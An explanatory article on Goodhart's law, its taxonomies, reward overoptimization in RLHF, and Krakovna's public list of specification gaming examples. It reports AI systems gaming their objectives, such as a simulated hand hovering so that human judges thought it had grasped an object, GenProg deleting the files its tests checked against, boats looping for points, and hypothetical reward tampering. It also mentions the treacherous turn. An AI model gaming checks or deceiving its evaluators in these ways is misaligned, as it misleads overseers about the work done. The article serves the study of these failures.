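# From Goodhart taxonomies and lists of gamed objectives to the measurement of reward overoptimization

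## What is Goodhart's law, and how does a reward get optimized?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the remark in 1975, about monetary policy. Social scientists adopted the idea, and so did AI developers, because many AI systems are trained to raise a measurable quantity. Developers hope that raising it will also raise what they care about, and often it does, up to a point.

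### From monetary targets to a proverb

In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation through an intermediate target, the amount of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes (incomes in current prices). By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart's own account, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), grants that the oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 would have done some damage anyway. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had made their targets.

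Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. He meant it as a throwaway line, and he recalls that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Economists soon had the Lucas critique, a related but more developed argument that people change their behaviour when the authorities change how they control it. Goodhart thinks his remark is a little more general because the authorities also have a reason to misbehave. They want to report success once they have set a target, so they may look away when the people they regulate manipulate the figures.

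The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea on his own. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in Hungary in May 1974, he argued that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the social process it was supposed to monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that Campbell came first and that he and Goodhart worked independently. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call Campbell's precedence arguable.

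One of Campbell's cases came from schools in Texarkana. Outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much each child's test score rose. They turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. In machine learning terms, the children's knowledge was the *true objective*, which is what the schools wanted. The test score was the *proxy*, the measurable quantity that people optimize in its place. Under ordinary teaching, children who know more tend to score higher, but the contract paid for any increase in score, including one that came from teaching the answers.

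The wording most people know came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which discusses the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge scientist who keeps a page on the law's history, finds her version more succinct and more general than the original.

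The proverb that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target is more general than Goodhart's original statement, but it also makes a different claim. Goodhart claimed only that a relationship people have observed between two quantities tends to break down once they try to exploit it. Campbell claimed that the more heavily a measure is used, the more corrupted it becomes, and that the underlying process gets worse too. The proverb leaves out both the matter of degree and the harm to the process, and it applies to every measure, however hard people optimize for it.

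A proxy can stop being a good measure even as the goal improves. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves this for a simple case in which the proxy is the goal plus an error, the goal and error follow a joint bell curve, and the goal varies more than the error. Among cases where the proxy exceeds some threshold, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises, so the proxy is no longer a good measure in Strathern's sense. Yet the average value of the goal in those cases keeps rising without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of the law. Finding out whether optimizing a proxy does harm therefore requires looking at the goal itself, because the proverb doesn't predict whether the goal will improve or get worse.

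### How a language model gets a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts its behaviour toward the actions that got higher rewards. This works well when a program can compute the reward, as with the score in a video game. But nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so developers train a second model on people's judgements to produce the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

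1. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response. That distribution is its *policy*. (In general a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions; for a language model, the action is the response.)
2. The policy generates pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people mark which of the two they prefer.
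3. Developers train a *reward model* on these comparisons. It is usually another language model, fitted with an output that gives a single number, and training pushes it to give the preferred response the higher number. Only differences between scores carry information, so adding ten points to every response would change nothing.
4. The policy now produces fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. This step repeats many times, with no person in the loop.

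The reward model is a proxy. It is trained on a limited number of comparisons, most of them between ordinary responses, and from these it has to estimate what people would think of any response. The fourth step then searches for responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

*Best-of-n sampling* is a simpler way to use the same reward model, and it leaves the policy unchanged. The policy draws n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Setting n = 1 gives the original policy, while setting n = 1,000 selects the response with the highest proxy score out of 1,000. Best-of-n takes a lot of computation for every answer, but researchers like it because they can set the amount of selection by choosing n.

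Measuring how this optimization affects the true objective would require people to judge many responses, which is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a fixed, large reward model in place of human judges. That model's score is the *gold reward*. Smaller reward models, trained on its labels, serve as proxies.

### Measuring how much optimization has taken place

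A curve of true performance against optimization needs a horizontal axis. Training steps will not do, since a step can be large or small depending on the settings, and best-of-n has no steps. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the policy it started as. Write π for the optimized policy and π₀ for the starting one. Then

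KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

The KL divergence from the starting policy to the new one is calculated from the responses that the new policy produces. For each response, one takes the natural logarithm of how many times more probable it has become, then averages the results. The natural logarithm gives a value in nats. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the KL divergence is 0. If the new policy always gives a single response that the starting policy would have given once in a thousand tries, the KL divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

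The KL divergence suits this purpose because optimization makes some responses more probable at the expense of others, and the divergence measures the total change regardless of whether it was good. Gao and colleagues found that it rises steadily during reinforcement learning. Many developers also limit it by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward during training. This *KL penalty* discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point.

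For best-of-n there is no need to estimate anything. The standard formula, which Gao and colleagues take from a 2020 paper on summarization by Stiennon and colleagues, is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation starts by giving each response a rank u, the share of the starting policy's responses that score below it on the proxy. If there are no ties, the ranks of random draws from the starting policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n produces a response of rank u with n·uⁿ⁻¹ times its original density. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, log n + (n − 1) log u, over the responses that best-of-n selects. Log u averages −1/n over those responses, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

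Given the assumption about ties, the distance depends only on n, and not on the prompt or the reward model's quality.

| Responses drawn (n) | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

The KL divergence grows very slowly with n. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried, takes sixty times the work and adds about 4 nats. Reaching 20 nats would require about 1.3 billion responses to every prompt.

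Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because each update starts from wherever the last one left the policy. Gao and colleagues report that without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They also found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to degrade it through overoptimization. So 10 nats represents a different amount of optimization in each method. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal within a few nats. KL divergence is therefore a useful measure of optimization within a single method but a poor one for comparing methods.

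### Three overlapping terms

*Specification gaming* means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The Texarkana contractors did this, and when caught they argued that the agreed goal had been to improve scores on that one test. Researchers tend to call the same behaviour *reward hacking* when the objective is a reward or a score, and many use the two terms interchangeably.

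*Overoptimization* means optimizing a proxy past the point where the true objective begins to fall. A reader can sometimes spot a reward hack in one transcript, but detecting overoptimization requires measuring the true objective at several levels of optimization. A policy could be well past that point without producing a single response that looks like a trick, and a system may cheat on a few tasks while its average true performance is still rising.

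Authors do not keep to these distinctions. In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant used "overoptimization" to include cases where further optimization is merely ineffective, so a true objective that levels off would count. Majka and El-Mhamdi list the 2022 measurements by Gao and colleagues among the notable cases of "reward-hacking", although those measurements show a curve of average scores. Anyone comparing claims across this literature has to check which event each writer means, since evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

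It takes the same care to judge whether earlier work predicted any of what researchers later measured or only supplied names for it. In 2017 and 2018, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, sorted Goodhart effects into four kinds: selection for noise, selection into unfamiliar territory, interference with cause and effect, and exploitation by other agents. Others compiled a public list of AI systems that had gamed their objectives. Gao and colleagues discussed the curves they published in 2022 in terms of those four kinds, but this doesn't show that the categories predicted the results. Fitting a finding into a category afterward is easy, especially when the categories are broad and, as Manheim and Garrabrant allow, often occur together. To count as a prediction, the earlier work would have to include a claim that the measurements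 could have contradicted, such as whether the true objective would fall or merely level off, or what kind of proxy would fail sooner.

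## What do the four kinds of Goodhart effect say?

The four kinds come from "Goodhart Taxonomy", a December 2017 forum post by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment non-profit. He argued that at least four mechanisms can break the link between a proxy and a goal once someone optimizes the proxy, and named them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. He announced the resulting paper in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) and credited David Manheim with helping to write up the scheme in more detail.

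### Earlier versions of the idea

Decision analysts already knew part of this. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. In one example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

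A related effect occurs even when nothing is estimated. Lewis (2014) pointed out in *Why the tails come apart* that people who are the most extreme on one trait are seldom the most extreme on another trait that correlates with it. Players in the NBA, the American basketball league, average about 6'7", yet Lewis notes that many thousands of taller American men don't play in it. Very tall people far outnumber extremely tall ones, so the larger group is more likely to include someone who also has exceptional speed and coordination.

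Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's curse. He argues in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* that a powerful optimizer of a proxy will in effect seek out the places where the proxy overstates the goal. Suppose five actions would each gain $10 and their estimates are off by about $2, while five others would each lose $20 and their estimates are off by about $100. Someone who chooses the action with the highest estimate will probably choose a losing one, because the estimates for those actions have the largest errors.

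Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had yet written out convincing conditions for when the curse applies, and he credited Garrabrant with a case where it does little harm. If proxy and goal follow a joint bell curve and correlate positively, picking the option with the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high goal value. Some other mechanism must be responsible when optimization makes things worse. Garrabrant first tried to separate the mechanisms in *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*, also from 2017, which lacked the causal kind he added in December.

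### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Garrabrant writes V for the goal and U for the proxy. In regressional Goodhart, U equals V plus noise, so choosing a high U means choosing high noise as well as high V. His example is height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps, but the league's most valuable player at the time was 6'3", and a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably not be as good.

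For this kind, he advises choosing the highest proxy value anyway, since it still gives the best expected result, and looking for proxies that correlate more closely with the goal. People who also want an accurate forecast can use a second proxy whose errors are independent of those in the first. Machine learning researchers do this when they set some data aside for testing. In data affected by regressional Goodhart, V is lower than expected from U but still rises as U rises. Garrabrant called this kind by far the most benign and the hardest to avoid, although *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that heavy-tailed noise can make it much less benign.

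Extremal Goodhart concerns cases unlike those that showed the correlation. Very high values of U may occur only under unusual conditions, which are so rare in ordinary data that V could be low under them without affecting the overall correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk, so his height was a poor guide to how well he could play basketball.

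In Garrabrant's mathematical example, U and V are drawn from a joint normal distribution, and every point outside a circle is discarded. Someone then draws k of the remaining points and keeps the one with the highest U, which is best-of-n sampling with k in place of n. Garrabrant gave no figures, so the table below assumes that before any points are discarded, U and V each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. It also assumes a circle of radius 3, which removes fewer than 3% of the points. The table shows averages for the point kept, calculated by numerical integration.

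| Points drawn (k) | Proxy U | Goal V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The goal V rises until roughly 100 draws and then declines, while the proxy U rises throughout. At U = 2.1, the correlation predicts a V of about 1.7, which is possible inside the circle. At U = 2.9, it predicts 2.3, but no point inside the circle has a V above 0.77. Without the circle, V would have kept rising, to about 3.9 at a million draws. Anyone who stopped at 100 draws would have seen V rising and could easily have mistaken this for the regressional kind.

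With unlimited draws, V returns to 0, its value for a random point, so optimization loses all its gains but does no further damage. The outcome is worse in a cruder example from *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*. There U is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, all equally likely, and V equals U except that V is 0 when U is 1,000. A single draw gives an average V of 499. Keeping the draw with the highest U out of 31 raises the average to its peak of 939, but the average falls to 368 with 1,000 draws and to about 7 with 5,000. So extremal Goodhart can leave V lower than no optimization would, depending on V's values in the extreme cases.

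One reader of the taxonomy post objected that predicting beyond the range of one's data is a different mistake from the one Goodhart's law describes. The objection concerned another of Garrabrant's examples, the human taste for sugar, which served our ancestors well when sugar was scarce but harms people who can eat as much as they like. Garrabrant agreed that not every mismatch between past data and present conditions counts as a Goodhart effect. He said it counts when conditions have changed because someone's optimization made the proxy large.

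To limit extremal Goodhart, Garrabrant recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it lies far from the cases in which people learned the proxy. One way to do this is quantilization, choosing at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the very best. In data, the sign of extremal Goodhart is that the goal rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, which can't happen if the proxy and the goal follow correlated bell curves.

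### Causal and adversarial Goodhart

Causal Goodhart arises when the goal causes the proxy, or when a third factor causes both. The two then correlate, but raising the proxy directly does not change the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller might take up basketball because good players tend to be tall, but playing would not make them taller.

This kind has the clearest test, because it appears when people raise the proxy themselves but not when they only select cases where the proxy is already high. Best-of-n only selects, since it leaves the policy unchanged. Garrabrant recommends selecting among existing cases where possible, and otherwise checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it. He admitted he could not think of a good AI example and expected AI systems to avoid this error easily.

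Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent whose goal, W, competes with V for the same resources. Once that agent knows that someone is selecting on U, it has a reason to make high U coincide with high W. Aspiring professionals who know that scouts like height may exaggerate theirs. Garrabrant considered this the main mechanism behind the original law, a view that fits Goodhart's own worry about regulated people manipulating the figures. Garrabrant also used it to explain the "treacherous turn", a scenario in which an AI system does what people want until it is powerful enough to take over.

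An adversary can also exploit extremal effects, since it is easier to tamper with a few extreme cases than with every case. Garrabrant offered few defences. Keeping the proxy secret may work against people, but he doubted it would work against a superintelligent system. He also suggested optimizing very hard for a proxy so simple that an adversary has almost no room to add anything to the winning option, but warned that this was not a good plan.

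He gave no test for the adversarial kind, but his model implies one. The link between proxy and goal should weaken after the other agent learns which proxy is in use, and should last longer if the proxy is kept secret.

### From forum post to paper

Manheim and Garrabrant further divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. In *model insufficiency*, the assumed relationship is an approximation that is accurate enough for ordinary cases but increasingly wrong beyond them. In *regime change*, a different relationship holds past some point. They also split causal Goodhart into three cases by causal structure: the proxy and goal may share a cause, another variable may lie between them, or someone may manipulate the metric directly.

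The largest additions concern the adversarial kind. The paper describes a regulator, who chooses a metric to reach a goal, and agents, who have their own goals and respond to the regulator's choice. Agents may act on their own goals, knowing how the regulator will select. They may also shape their behaviour around the regulator's metric, which the paper calls Campbell's law. In the *cobra effect*, the regulator offers an incentive and the agents respond in a way that defeats its purpose. The name comes from a story, probably apocryphal, about a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them.

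Manheim and Garrabrant also write that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, and that AI therefore makes them especially serious. Measurements could contradict that claim, but it predicts only that more optimization makes the effects worse. The paper gives no rate at which optimization should harm the goal and no way to predict when the harm will begin.

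They released four versions of the paper between 13 March 2018 and 24 February 2019. The preprint's record lists no journal or conference, so the paper seems never to have been peer reviewed.

### Objections to the scheme

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* contains the most detailed criticism, mainly of the regressional kind. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height is an imperfect guide to ability, but selecting on it doesn't make it a worse one. The example therefore involves neither the collapse described in Goodhart's wording nor the worsening of the measure described in the proverb. On this view, regressional Goodhart means only that people who can't measure something perfectly won't optimize it perfectly. The critic would keep the name Goodhart for failures beyond that unavoidable error.

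The critic mentions in passing that the correlation between two quantities usually shrinks when one looks only at the top of the range. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case depends on this shrinkage, so regressional Goodhart satisfies the proverb if a good measure is one that correlates with the goal among the selected cases, but not if it is one worth selecting on. The choice of definition affects how to read experiments, because on the critic's definition a goal that rises more slowly than its proxy would not count as a Goodhart effect.

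The critic also found the adversarial kind too broad to be useful and proposed splitting it by how an employer or designer can get an agent's incentives wrong. The incentive may be strongest for the wrong outcome, or it may be strongest for the right outcome but steer the agent away before it gets there. In one example of the latter, an agent learning to navigate a room found positive reward hard to reach and negative reward plentiful, so it learned to walk out of bounds and end the episode at once. The agent may also corrupt the information its reward depends on.

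Another complaint was that Garrabrant defined regressional, extremal and perhaps causal Goodhart in terms of statistics, but adversarial Goodhart in terms of agents. Using two vocabularies makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The critic came to accept this as probably the best anyone can do.

Manheim replied under *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that the 2018 paper had already called the adversarial kind less clear than the others and in need of more work. He had since tried to classify failures involving several agents, with less success than he had hoped. His one firm conclusion was that every such failure is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, adversarial Goodhart describes who triggers the other three mechanisms and is not a fourth mechanism itself, so on a graph of goal against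 proxy it might look like any of them.

### Other ways to sort the same failures

The critic suggested testing the scheme by trying to sort each case from existing lists of examples, including the public list of AI systems gaming their objectives, into one of the four kinds. In August 2019, the alignment researchers Krakovna and Kumar did something similar for whole classes of AI problem in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*. They traced the steps between what a designer wants and what a system does, and asked which kind of Goodhart effect enters at each step.

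| Step | What can go wrong | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| From the designer's wishes to the best objective that the chosen formalism can express | The formalism cannot capture everything the designer wants | Regressional |
| From that best objective to the one the designer writes down | Specification gaming; harmful side effects | Extremal |
| From the written objective to the running code | The system tampers with its reward or its feedback | Causal |

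They classed specification gaming as regime change, because the intended behaviour scores well but some behaviour outside the situations the designer had in mind scores better. They classed side effects as model insufficiency, because an objective that ignores a vase gives the same score whether or not the vase breaks. They classed tampering as causal Goodhart, for which Garrabrant had no AI example, and described a simulated environment in which an agent earns reward for delivering diamonds. If the agent changes the reward function to give reward for rocks, its reward rises but the number of diamonds does not.

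Krakovna and Kumar were unsure about two parts of their mapping. A badly chosen formalism could err systematically and so produce extremal effects, which makes the first two rows harder to tell apart. They also found no single place for adversarial Goodhart, since an adversary can exploit any gap between the designer's wishes and the running code. This agrees with Manheim's view that adversaries work through the other mechanisms.

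In 2025 a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, started from causal diagrams instead. It treats every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about how an intervention affects a target. People can be wrong about the structure (what causes what), the function (how much one thing changes another) or the randomness (how chance factors are distributed). Each kind of mistake can arise for three reasons, which gives nine categories. People may have been wrong from the start, the world may have changed since they learned, or their own action may have disrupted the relationship.

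Mateusz classifies causal Goodhart as an error of structure, extremal Goodhart as an error of function, and adversarial Goodhart as a case of the world having changed between learning and acting. None of Garrabrant's kinds corresponds to an error about randomness, such as planning as though very severe accidents were much rarer than they are. Mateusz also counts something as a Goodhart failure only if people would have acted differently had they known better. Garrabrant's simplest regressional case doesn't meet that standard, because the option with the highest proxy value was still the right choice. The critic of 2019 would agree that this case is not a failure.

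These classifications disagree about specific behaviour as well as about definitions. Krakovna and Kumar class an objective that peaks in the wrong place as extremal Goodhart, whereas the critic treats it as one way that delegating to an agent with other goals can fail. Krakovna and Kumar class tampering as causal because the system raises the proxy by a path that bypasses the goal. Mateusz describes regressional Goodhart in almost the same way, as an intervention that affects the measure directly as well as through the target. Knowing a behaviour's label in one of these schemes therefore does little to predict what a measurement will find. Garrabrant's claims about how each kind behaves are more useful, since an experimenter can check whether the goal starts to decline under stronger selection, or whether the problem disappears when nobody intervenes on the proxy.

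## What did the public list of specification gaming examples collect?

The critic who suggested testing the four kinds on real cases had a collection of them available. On 2 April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, published a short post, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018), which linked to a public spreadsheet where each row describes one case of specification gaming.

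### How Krakovna built the list

The first version had 30 examples, most of them from existing lists. The writer Gwern Branwen kept one on his website, and the machine learning researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan had gathered others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), released a few weeks earlier, collected anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and virtual creatures by simulated evolution. Krakovna gave each case a short description, the original source and a credit for whoever had passed it on. Anyone could submit more through an online form.

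She called specification gaming a somewhat vague category and included only behaviour that was clearly a hack, which ruled out solutions that were merely poor. She checked submissions against the definition and left out behaviour that was only surprising.

This rule requires judgement, and careful collectors could apply it differently. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. The circuit worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory and on that chip. It also got worse when he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit. Krakovna's list includes the circuit, but Lehman and colleagues discuss it among legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. It did what Thompson had selected it to do, so whether it gamed anything depends on whether he also wanted it to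 work at other temperatures and on other chips.

In a comment preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, one reader objected that "gaming" and "hack" suggest that the system knows what the user wants and decides to violate it. None of the listed examples requires such knowledge or intent, and most of the systems had no representation of the designer's wishes.

### What causes the behaviour

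In April 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and seven colleagues used the list in *Specification gaming*, an article for machine learning researchers that reported around 60 examples. They kept the usual definition of specification gaming but used "specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. They then went through the ways a specification can be wrong.

*Reward shaping* means rewarding an agent for steps along the way because the final goal is hard to reach by trial and error. The best-known example on the list comes from the racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted a boat to finish the course as fast as possible, and they rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described this for OpenAI in 2016, and Krakovna used it as her classic example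 when she launched the list.

Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is *potential-based*. A potential is a number Φ assigned to every state of the environment. At each step the agent receives the change in potential, Φ(new state) − Φ(old state), with a small correction if later rewards count for less. A loop ends in the state where it began, so the rewards around it add up to zero. The reward in a 1998 entry was not potential-based. An agent learning to ride a bicycle earned reward for moving toward a goal and lost none for moving away, and it learned to ride in a loop. On a lap that goes ten metres closer and then ten metres back, such an agent would collect ten metres' worth of reward instead of zero.

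The designer can also describe the final outcome wrongly. In one task, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. *Specification gaming* made it sound as though more height earned more reward, so anyone predicting the exploit from that description could well have predicted the wrong one. A reader of the forum copy asked why the robot had not put the red block upside down on top of the blue one, which would have raised the face further. The reply was that the agent got a fixed reward once the face was more than 3 cm up, and flipping the block was the easier way to get it.

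Learning the reward from people's judgements avoids having to write it down, but the learned reward can be wrong too. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the person judging it thought it had succeeded. A later copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, contains six cases, about a tenth of the list, in which an agent exploited a learned reward or the person whose judgements it was learned from. Of the cases on the list, these most resemble what can happen in RLHF.

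Many of the other examples exploit simulator bugs. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and awarded a perfect score. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases matter outside simulators because the designer's real mistake was a false assumption about the environment. The designer of a traffic management system may likewise assume that the routing software has no security holes.

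The last cause is *reward tampering*, in which a system changes the objective itself or whatever stores it. The article gives only hypothetical examples, such as a traffic system that nudges people toward destinations that are easier to reach. Krakovna wrote elsewhere that nobody yet had a real example of an agent gaining control of its reward channel.

The list included an example from GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by breeding variants of it and keeping those that do best on a set of tests. In one experiment, the score depended on how well a variant's output matched a target stored in text files. One variant deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that variant and all its peers, though the programs were still broken. Under Krakovna and Kumar's scheme, this is causal Goodhart. Garrabrant had no AI example of that kind in December 2017, although the list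 traces this case to a 2013 paper.

Krakovna and colleagues also argued that getting the specification right should matter more as algorithms improve. A weak algorithm may never find the loophole in a slightly wrong specification, so it does roughly what the designer wanted, whereas a stronger one finds the loophole and fails. They gave no measurements to support this claim, but Pan and colleagues later tested it. Krakovna and colleagues also acknowledged that gaming and welcome ingenuity lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. Their example of ingenuity was Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which surprised experts.

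### The anecdotes from digital evolution

The collection by Lehman and colleagues is better sourced than Krakovna's spreadsheet, which includes one entry from a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner and another from a comment on the website Hacker News. Lehman and colleagues wrote to mailing lists in their field, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes. The researchers who had seen the events supplied the accounts and became co-authors. The final version appeared in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020.

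Lehman and colleagues sorted the anecdotes into four groups: fitness functions (the scores that decide which candidates breed) that rewarded the wrong thing, exploited bugs, valid solutions that nobody had expected, and resemblances to biology. In the later copy of the spreadsheet, 14 entries credit Lehman and colleagues, all describing cases from the first two groups. They connect the first group to Goodhart's and Campbell's laws, and say that the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select.

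Many of the full stories describe what happened when the researcher tried to fix the problem, which a one-line entry leaves out. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump. He first scored them on the highest point their centre of gravity reached, and some grew into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on the height reached by the block that had started lowest. By this measure, some creatures improved their jumps almost tenfold. They had grown a long pole with a heavy head, and they toppled over so that the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

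Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system first measured each mutant in a test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to climb, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever those inputs appeared. Ofria changed the inputs to match the normal environment, but the organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and an even chance of copying quickly afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent during the run itself.

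The organisms had no goals and could not know they were being tested. Selection alone produced behaviour that looks like adversarial Goodhart. In Garrabrant's scheme, that category requires an agent, so the case fits only if a population under selection counts as one.

Lehman and colleagues also explain why so few of these cases had been published. Researchers treat them as bugs to fix, and journals expect papers to report only the final experiment.

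### Reception and upkeep

When Krakovna reviewed the list, it had about 50 examples, 20 of them submitted through the form. She had spent about ten hours on it, and it had become far more popular than she expected. People enjoyed reading about AI systems that cheat, and the common format made cases easy to refer to. She thought crowdsourcing had kept the list current and given contributors a sense of shared ownership. She also found the list useful in argument. People who hear of one exploit tend to reply that the designer should simply close the loophole, but that reply is harder to defend when there are 50 examples.

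Other readers mostly valued the list as proof that specification gaming happens. One of them used to make up an example in conversation, unsure whether it had ever occurred, and now had real ones to cite. Researchers came to treat the existence of specification gaming as settled. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call it a commonly studied way for an AI system to end up with an unintended goal, then turn to systems that learn a wrong goal from a correct specification. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, introduces the term to policymakers.

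The list is less useful as a source of test cases. A one-line description of an old experiment is seldom enough to run it again, so researchers who want tests have to build them. A few months before the list appeared, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a suite of small environments, including some for reward gaming, which Krakovna helped to design. Forum writers still cite the list when discussing tests of newer systems, as in a March 2025 post about how language models fail on a set of safety benchmarks.

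The list seems to have nearly stopped growing after 2020. It went from 30 entries in April 2018 to around 60 in April 2020, and a copy saved no later than April 2024 has 62. Only one of those 62 has a source from after 2019, a 2021 paper about a simulated cheetah that was rewarded for speed and caused an overflow error. Entries have also disappeared, including one quoted in Mind Matters (2018), an online magazine, about a self-driving car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles.

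The 2024 copy of the list has only one entry about a language model. A coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the model learned to write obscene text in natural language. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. Catalogues of language model exploits have since appeared elsewhere.

### What such a list can support

The list contains dozens of examples of specification gaming, though one genuine case would be enough to prove that it occurs. The examples span four decades and very different methods, from the rule-based program Eurisko in the early 1980s to deep reinforcement learning. This variety is good evidence that specification gaming does not come from one flawed algorithm.

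The list is much better evidence that specification gaming happens than of how often it happens. Krakovna and colleagues call these behaviours common in the same sentence that mentions their 60 examples, but 60 cases in nearly forty years are equally consistent with something rare. Nobody counted the systems that did what their designers wanted. The selection also biases the list in both directions. Amusing cases are more likely to reach a list that people read for fun, and Lehman and colleagues call their own selection a "greatest hits" collection. Dull cases go unreported, as do those that researchers fix without comment or never notice. Lehman and colleagues suggested surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them, which would at least give a rate of self-reported surprise.

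Krakovna's rule also affects what evidence the list can provide, because it excludes solutions that are merely poor. Regressional Goodhart, where selection on a noisy proxy picks up some of the noise, produces such solutions, which are somewhat worse than they look but involve no visible trick. So the list could hardly include the kind of failure that Garrabrant thought hardest to avoid, however common it might be.

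The list also can't show that the four kinds predicted anything. In the 2024 copy, 35 of the 62 entries have sources from 2017 or earlier, and most of those systems had misbehaved before Garrabrant published his taxonomy. The later cases are on the list because they went wrong, so it leaves out any case where the taxonomy would have predicted a failure that didn't happen.

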